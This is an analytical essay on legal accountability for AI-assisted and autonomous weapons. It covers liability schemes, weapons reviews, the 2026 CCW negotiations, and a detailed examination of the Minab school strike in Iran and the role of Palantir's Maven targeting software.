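The payments would also give states a financial reason to avoid mistakes. Suppose drones of this type wrongly kill 20 civilians a year and the state owes $500,000 for each death, or $10 million in all. A better camera that halved the deaths would save the state $5 million a year in payments, so it would be worth buying for the savings alone if it cost less than that per year.

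States have shown little enthusiasm for rules of this kind. Crootof notes that they have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage, but that few have entered into force. A rich state might also treat $10 million as an acceptable price for a useful weapon. Crootof intends the scheme to work alongside criminal law, but a government might offer payment in the hope of avoiding a trial.

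### The minibus under three sets of facts

The outcome depends heavily on what people did before the launch. The table gives a likely result for each route. For claims against the supplier, it assumes that the attacking state is the United States.

| Route | The colonel knew the error rate and chose a busy road | Nobody tested the drone | Thorough tests missed a new kind of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
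| War crime charge against the colonel | Possible where recklessness is enough, doubtful at the International Criminal Court | Difficult, unless the colonel avoided testing on purpose | None |
| Command responsibility | Possible for the colonel's superiors, if the colonel committed a crime | Unlikely, for lack of an underlying crime | None |
| State responsibility | Strong claim that the state failed to take precautions | Strong claim, for the same reason | Weak, since the attack may have been lawful |
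| Claim against the supplier | Barred as arising from combat | Barred as arising from combat | Barred as arising from combat |
| War tort, 2016 version | Payment | Payment, if the attack was a serious violation | Payment only if the attack was a serious violation |
| War tort, 2022 version | Payment | Payment | Payment |

Officers face less criminal risk if their air force never tested a drone than if it tested the drone and ignored the results. Rules that apply before a strike can correct this by requiring someone to find out how the drone performs.

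### Weapons reviews and the American directive

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful before they adopt it. Gaeta, whom Bo cites, suggests that a reviewer who seriously neglects this duty might be criminally responsible. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), proposes more detailed duties for autonomous weapons, including realistic tests and a new review whenever a change significantly affects how a weapon finds and attacks targets.

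The second point matters because software changes after approval. If an update raised the drone's error rate from one in fifty to one in twenty, the original review would no longer describe the weapon in use. Moving the drone to a different place can also make the review outdated, even without an update, as Maven's reported difficulty with desert terrain suggests.

Reviewers also need to test whether a system attacks things it should leave alone. A system can recognise trucks very well and still attack minibuses if its developers gave it few examples of vehicles that are not targets. According to Bo, many states acknowledge that it is still difficult to train systems to recognise people who are wounded, surrendering or no longer fighting.

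The main American rule is the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, which Lyngaas reported was still in effect in May 2026. The directive does not define its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which appears in nearly the same words in the Pentagon's 2020 guidelines on AI. The 2012 version, which Spadaro quotes, required "appropriate care" from anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon. In the example, that requirement covers the colonel and the captain, and perhaps a general above them, but it does not establish which of them had to know the error rate.

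### An officer who signs for the error rate

An air force could settle that question by naming an officer who must accept the rate in writing before anyone uses the weapon. For the minibus strike, the form might state that the drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in fifty for a truck, about a hundred civilian vehicles use the road each hour, and the mission will last two hours. The officer would then be accepting about four mistaken identifications. That form is much harder to sign than one that describes the drone as 98% accurate.

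A signature would also help a prosecutor, because it would prove what the officer knew. Unlike the general in the "blank check" proposal, the officer would answer for a stated risk on a stated road, not for whatever the weapon might do. If the drone then attacked four minibuses, investigators could ask whether the risk was reasonable, but if it attacked forty, they would know to look for a fault that the tests had missed or somebody had hidden.

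The proposal's obvious weakness is that nobody has agreed how many errors are too many. Bo finds no consensus among states and asks whether a weapon would be inherently indiscriminate at an error rate of 50% or 70%. Armed forces also lack good figures for how often people misidentify targets, so an officer cannot easily compare the drone with a human crew. A written acceptance would at least produce examples that lawyers and inspectors could compare.

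The form could also create a new moral crumple zone if the air force gave it to a captain with no power to refuse. As with the blank check, whoever signs must have the power to keep the weapon on the ground.

### Suppliers' terms and the Anthropic dispute

Suppliers can also set limits through their software terms. In 2026 this led to a legal battle between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Lyngaas reports that Claude was among the tools that sifted data to flag possible targets in the war in Iran. Anthropic had insisted on some limits on the use of its technology, and Hegseth, the defense secretary, called its chief executive an "ideological lunatic" over the demand.

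Outside observers read the dispute differently. Anna Hehir, who works on military AI at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, calls the government's response attempted retaliation. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) sees the company as trying to put guardrails around its systems. Corn, the former Pentagon lawyer, told CNN that the dispute was mainly about how fast a military can reasonably "run with scissors".

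Each side can appeal to a principle about responsibility. A supplier often knows better than its customer how a model fails, and it seems wrong to sell a tool for a job the maker believes it cannot do safely. But commanders and ministers, unlike a private company, answer in law for the use of force. If a company could veto particular missions, an elected government would lose some control over decisions it remained responsible for.

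Terms of use would do little for the minibus victims. If the air force broke a term that barred fully autonomous attacks, the company could claim breach of contract or perhaps withdraw its software, but the families are not parties to the contract. The term might even protect the company, which could cite it as proof that the air force had misused the software. The term is mainly useful to an investigator as evidence of a warning. If the company barred a use because its model was unreliable, the officer who went ahead had reason to know the risk.

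### What governments agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support. Human Rights Watch (2025) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using this rule to prevent negotiations on a binding treaty.

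Under the expert group's draft, as it stood in December 2025, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible at all times for their decisions about autonomous weapons, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". States must ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible human chain of command, and must have effective internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations. They should also provide understandable interfaces and training. In *Box V* (2026), a statement to the group, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed the clause about machines.

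Under the draft's definition, the minibus drone counts as an autonomous weapon even though people chose what it should look for. A treaty based on the draft would not cover decision-support systems such as the one in the workshop strike.

By the summer of 2026 the text also required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments in August to keep these requirements, but the group dropped them from the final report it adopted in early September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the weaker text to Russia, the United States and some other states. The final report still affirmed that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control. But without traceability, a state can promise that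 a human will answer for a strike while using a weapon whose decisions nobody can reconstruct.

The ICRC wanted two further limits. It proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It would also let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, which would rule out civilian vehicles even while they carry troops. Its working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service, which a weapon might attack after it has become civilian again.

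A review conference in November had to decide what to do with the draft. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating binding rules. NPR reported that Russia delayed proceedings on the first day by objecting to the agenda, and that the United States then proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines. According to Reuters, as cited in *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, about 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel held that existing humanitarian law was enough.

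The delegates agreed on a compromise early on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that experts now have two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop".

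The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could view it positively or negatively, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". The agreement does commit the major military powers to working on a text, which they had avoided for more than a decade, but it bans nothing, and the same consensus rule will apply when the two years end.

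### Whether existing law is enough

The case for existing law begins with the commander's accountability, which almost everyone accepts. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser to the ICRC, told NPR that "the commander remains accountable," although the ICRC wants new rules. Filler likewise sees AI as the latest in a long history of weapons that distance soldiers from the people they kill, and denies that it changes the moral structure of war. If a commander must already take precautions with artillery, the same duty covers a drone that chooses its own targets.

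The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller adds that human soldiers also kill civilians by mistake without committing a crime. A soldier who fires on a car, honestly believing it is a tank, is not a war criminal. Heller argues that autonomous weapons create a problem only if they leave more deaths unpunished than human soldiers do, and he expects them to leave fewer because they will recognize targets better. Bo replies that this comparison treats people and machines as alternatives when they mostly work together, so a wrong target often results from errors by both. Bo also objects to accepting the existing gap in accountability as the standard.

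Heller is right that a weapon that kills fewer civilians should not count as worse just because its errors are harder to prosecute. But commanders, who always have a duty to use force lawfully, are not always criminally liable when a weapon kills the wrong people. The claim that they always remain responsible blurs this difference between duty and liability. In the table's third column, the colonel did everything the duty required, and no existing legal route offers the families much.

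Enforcement is weak even when someone was at fault. Bo notes that there have been few criminal cases about the conduct of hostilities, with or without AI. This is partly because the law mainly punishes intended harm and partly because governments lack the will to pursue the rest. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's description of strikes after which the analyst blames pressure from the commander, the commander blames the analyst's file, and everyone concludes that they did nothing wrong; when software is involved, each of them can blame that too.

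Speed creates a further difficulty because the law assesses the proportionality of each strike separately. Hehir points out that a force could carry out 1,000 lawful strikes in a day and kill thousands of civilians, and no commander would have to justify the total number of civilian deaths. The UN draft would begin to address this for autonomous weapons by limiting how long they operate, the area they cover and the number of attacks they make.

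Existing law is therefore enough to convict a colonel who knew the risk and ignored it, if someone investigates and a court accepts recklessness as sufficient. It does much less to hold officers responsible when they avoid finding out about the risk, or to help families whose relatives died in a lawful mistake. New rules could help with both, but only if someone independent applies them. The December draft leaves investigation to "internal mechanisms", so the air force that sent the drone could still be the only body to examine why it hit the minibus.

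## The Minab school strike worked through

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles wrecked the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), on land that had once belonged to the base. Within days critics suspected that AI had picked the target, and within three weeks unnamed sources were blaming people instead. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but published nothing, so the available evidence consists of satellite images, a few official statements and many anonymous accounts.

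### The deaths and the investigation

Most counts of the dead come from Iranian officials. In the first week, Iran's ambassador in Geneva said 150 students had died, according to Stewart and Ali's Reuters report, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Iranian authorities then told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026). State media put the toll at 168, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, which adds that there has been no final count. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* reports that the Minab prosecutor later counted 156. An EFE news agency story in ABC Color, *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), breaks that total down into 120 pupils, 26 school staff, nine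 parents and a worker from a nearby clinic.

A journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* doubted the Iranian figures, partly because some people spoke of dead boys at what reporters called a girls' school. But EFE describes a school for both sexes, and 73 of the 120 pupils it counts were boys, so the early reports were probably wrong to call it a girls' school.

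American missiles almost certainly hit the school, although the United States has not accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, linked the strike to an American attack in testimony to the House of Representatives, according to ABC Color. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible and had committed a war crime.

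The Pentagon's inquiry began in March under a general from outside Central Command. An unnamed official quoted by Lawfare said it would establish "how this mistake happened", taking for granted that there had been one. Officials say the inquiry has been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon says it is still going on. In October The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, intended to withhold the report until after the elections. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 27 November. The main press accounts mention no disciplinary action, though the military could have taken some without announcing it.

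Members of Congress have pressed the Pentagon for answers with little success. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the Maven Smart System had helped identify the school as a target, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly because of the investigation, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its report on the investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). The House version of the annual defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days cannot start while the Pentagon maintains the investigation is unfinished, and an analyst cited in Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* expects the bill to be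 delayed until early 2027. Democrats, who won both houses in November, have signalled they will investigate the war, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops*.

### What the software contributed

Albergotti published the first detailed defense of the software in March. His sources were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. They blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs, and said analysts had either missed the school or failed to enter it in the targeting database. The account is plausible, but much of it describes how fixed targets usually reach a list. Albergotti wrote that the base was likely on the old list, but he cited no one who had seen the entry.

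Six months later, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry gave Bloomberg a fuller account, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They agreed that the error began with people. The main military intelligence database still classified the school as an IRGC facility, and it was entered into Maven under that classification along with other potential targets. The site was then among the targets recommended for the first day. The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.

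Both accounts trace the false fact to human intelligence work, so they conflict less than the headlines about them suggest. The second account adds that software may have helped the error persist. Its sources were closer to the evidence, though they too were anonymous and may have wanted to influence how people receive the report. That account also leaves open whether Maven or staff using it ranked the school as a first-day target. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly notes that nothing published shows that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school.

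Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing pointed to a fault in its software. In that statement, Palantir did not deny that staff used Maven on this target. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. The addition suggests that somebody thought software could have caught this kind of error, though it does not prove negligence.

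| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The school was visibly separate from the base | Commercial satellite images showing walls and entrances by 2017, and a soccer pitch and play markings in 2018 |
| The attackers aimed at the school building | The UN mission's finding |
| The main database still listed an IRGC facility | Unnamed officials |
| An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in an unconnected system | Unnamed officials |
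| Maven helped put the site on the first day's list | Unnamed officials |
| Staff trusted Maven to catch old data | Unnamed officials |

NDTV relays a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. But the walls and play markings were already there in early 2019, seven years before the strike. Either the image was older than reported, or it did show the changes and nobody recognised them. The second possibility would put more of the fault on whoever examined the image.

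The UN mission reported that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site without adequately verifying it, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. If that is correct, planners had a reason to attack besides the old classification, and somebody must have judged that reason good enough. Accounts of the Pentagon's own inquiry emphasise the classification instead.

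### Who could have known about the school

About three dozen people took part in the strike, from the first intelligence to the launch, according to Berliner Zeitung's summary of Bloomberg's findings in *Palantir-KI Maven*. The table groups them with the people who shaped the conditions they worked in. The middle column is partly inference, and an inquiry would have to confirm each entry.

| Contributor | What they knew or could have known | What they might have done |
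|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | That the site had changed | Reported it to the keepers of the main database, if the rules allowed |
| Keepers of the main database | That images contradicted the entry | Corrected it, and connected the separate system |
| Central Command's targeting staff | The age of the data and images | Asked for a new image or searched for the site online |
| Palantir | What Maven did not check, and perhaps what staff expected of it | Warned users, or built the new function earlier |
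| Lawyers and specialists who estimated civilian harm | What the file contained | Made their approval depend on a current image |
| Commander who approved the strike | That the review had been rushed | Postponed the site |
| Hegseth | That commanders wanted to keep more civilian-protection staff | Kept them, or required their review |
| Officials who demanded the opening assault | That more than 1,000 targets in a day would leave little time for checks | Reduced the first wave |

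The analyst who noticed the changes apparently had no control over the target list, and the commander who could have removed the school from it apparently did not know about the changes, so it would be hard to blame either for the whole outcome. The people responsible for the two unconnected systems are easier to blame, because analysts reportedly knew that parts of the database were out of date. Someone who knew this could have foreseen that a civilian building might still be labeled as military, even without having heard of Minab.

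Palantir's responsibility depends on what its employees knew. The company employs several former senior military officials, some of whom maintain the software at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa. If they heard military staff say that Maven would catch old intelligence and did not correct them, the contract would be a poor excuse. If the staff never said this, Palantir could reasonably have assumed that the military was checking its own data.

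The evidence about what Hegseth knew is better. Defense One (2026) reports that he polled commanders on three ways to shrink the civilian-protection programme. Nine chose the mildest, a 65% cut in staff that kept the programme working. The actual cut was about 90%, and *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on Civilian Harm War in Iran* (Office of Senator Luján, 2026) complains that it removed civilian-harm specialists from the teams that develop targets. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, although ProPublica reports that the military refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. Hegseth could not have foreseen this mistake, but his commanders' answers gave him reason to think that the cuts went too far.

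The UN mission concluded that the United States was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, which is more serious than negligence. That finding concerns a state, whereas a criminal conviction would require proof that a particular person was aware of the risk. The mission's conclusion does not indicate whether prosecutors should look at the database's managers, the targeting staff or the commander. The mission is also not a court, and the US government rejects its findings.

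### Whether the last review could have caught the error

The final review was deliberately hurried. Staff had a few days for work that had previously taken weeks or months, and in that time they reassessed and cleared more than 1,000 potential targets, according to Berliner Zeitung. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon special counsel, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit targets planned in advance is different from acting quickly under attack, especially when a country chooses to start the operation.

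People did review the Minab site. Lawyers checked whether it was a lawful target, specialists estimated the harm to civilians, and the approving commander judged the intelligence sufficient and the precautions adequate. Investigators found that everyone along the chain firmly but wrongly believed the site was still an IRGC facility.

Many reviewers add little protection if they all start from the same entry. Suppose five reviewers each have a 50% chance of spotting the school. If they look at different evidence, the chance that all five miss it is about 3%. If the first looks at the evidence and the other four only confirm that the file is consistent, the chance rises to 50%.

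Albergotti describes a similar weakness in the check normally done 24 to 48 hours before an attack. A reviewer who notices an anomaly can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images. But without that comparison, a reviewer with outdated information would have little reason to suspect anything and request one. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab.

Checking sources outside the file could have worked. The school had a website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. A ten-minute open search for each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one ten-hour shift for 17 people. Searching in Persian, on computers separate from classified networks, might take longer, but that was still little time to ask of a military that had chosen when the war would begin.

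The civilian-harm team would have been the natural group to do this. Its reviews, which were not mandatory but had become routine, included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target and looking for less dangerous ways to attack. Nobody from the team reviewed Minab, partly because so few members were left and partly because somebody decided not to involve them in planning. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

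### Where the blame went

Each explanation of the strike spares somebody, including those that may be true.

| Explanation | Whom it spares | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI did it | Planners, commanders and the people who cut the checks | Who entered the label and who approved the strike |
| Humans did it | Palantir, and the officials who made Maven central to targeting | Which of the thousands of humans |
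| The data were old | Those who relied on the data | Who had to update them, and who knew they were old |
| Staff relied too much on AI | Those who promoted the software and set the pace | Why staff expected it to catch errors |
| Many small failures added up | Everyone, to some degree | Which failures were serious |
| The matter is under investigation | Everyone, for as long as the investigation lasts | All of it |

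Critics and headline writers did most to shift blame towards the machine. NDTV's headline attributes the strike to an AI kill chain, whereas the officials Bloomberg interviewed cited a combination of old intelligence, haste, staff cuts and reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not publicly blamed Maven. Cooper had said that humans make the final decision on what to attack, which would make it awkward to blame a machine.

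The claim that staff relied too much on AI could become the most useful one for the Pentagon, because it sounds like criticism of a machine while blaming the people who used it. The Navy similarly blamed the crew and praised the radar when it explained the Vincennes disaster. In the past year the Pentagon has rapidly made Maven central to its operations. If it criticises staff in its report for trusting the system, it should also state what their superiors told them the system could do.

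Palantir and the military can also blame each other. The company says checking the intelligence was not its job, and people familiar with its contracts say the government has primary responsibility for the data. Some staff apparently thought Maven was doing the checking. If all this is accurate, each side left the task to the other, and the inquiry should identify who was responsible for making sure the intelligence was checked.

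So far, silence has protected the Pentagon more than any claim that a machine was to blame. In July, Trump predicted on Fox News that nobody would ever be able to explain the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the inquiry had by then interviewed service members involved in the strike. The United States did not appear when relatives brought a claim for damages in Tehran in November, according to Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US*. An Iranian expert told that court that AI cannot relieve people of their duty to verify a target, but no American official is known to have argued otherwise.

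### The case for an ordinary intelligence failure

The Minab strike may have had little to do with AI. The false label was years old, and an officer working from a paper list would have found the same label. People decided to keep two databases apart, to cut the protection staff and to attack more than 1,000 targets in a day. American forces have made comparable mistakes without a machine choosing the target, as in Kabul in 2021, when they misidentified a target and killed ten civilians. On this reading, people suspected AI mainly because it was already a subject of public argument.

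The best reply is that Maven made the pace possible. If staff had needed hours for each step that Maven cut to minutes, they might have prepared a shorter list for the first day and spent longer on each site. The school might still have been hit, because the IRGC's naval division was high on Central Command's list and a shorter list might well have included its supposed facility in Minab. The suggestion that staff skipped a check because they trusted Maven would link the software to the deaths more directly, but it comes only from unnamed officials.

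The wrong classification therefore looks like an ordinary intelligence failure, though the software may have helped it go unnoticed. The case is weak evidence that blaming machines protects institutions. The Pentagon has not blamed the software, and it would have had the same reasons to delay an embarrassing report if its staff had compiled the list by hand.

### Records that would settle the open questions

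After al-Rawi's death, Central Command said it could not tell whether AI had played a part. But the military reportedly documented every step of the Minab strike, so the Pentagon could probably answer most of the remaining questions.

| Question | Present answer | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did American missiles hit the school? | Almost certainly | Launch records |
| Was the building the intended target? | Yes, according to the UN mission | The coordinates in the target file |
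| Did software create the false label? | Nothing published suggests so | The database entry's history of changes |
| Did Maven raise the site's priority? | Unknown | Maven's inputs and rankings for the first day's list |
| Did anyone in the chain see the 2019 note? | Unknown | Access logs for the system that held it |
| Why did staff expect Maven to flag old data? | Unknown | Training materials, messages and interviews |
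| Did the approver have time to check? | Doubtful | Timestamps, and the number of sites the review removed |
| Who left out the civilian-harm team? | Unknown | Planning orders and the names on them |
| Did planners believe a commander was there? | Yes, according to the UN mission | The intelligence attached to the target |

No record can show what would have happened without Maven, but an experiment could help. Investigators could disguise the Minab file, mix it with files on real military sites, and give the set to analysts who did not work on the campaign. Half the analysts would use Maven as it was in February and half would work without it, all with the same time per file. If both groups approved the school equally often, the software probably made little difference to how well people checked. Repeating the test with more time per file would show how much the hurry mattered.
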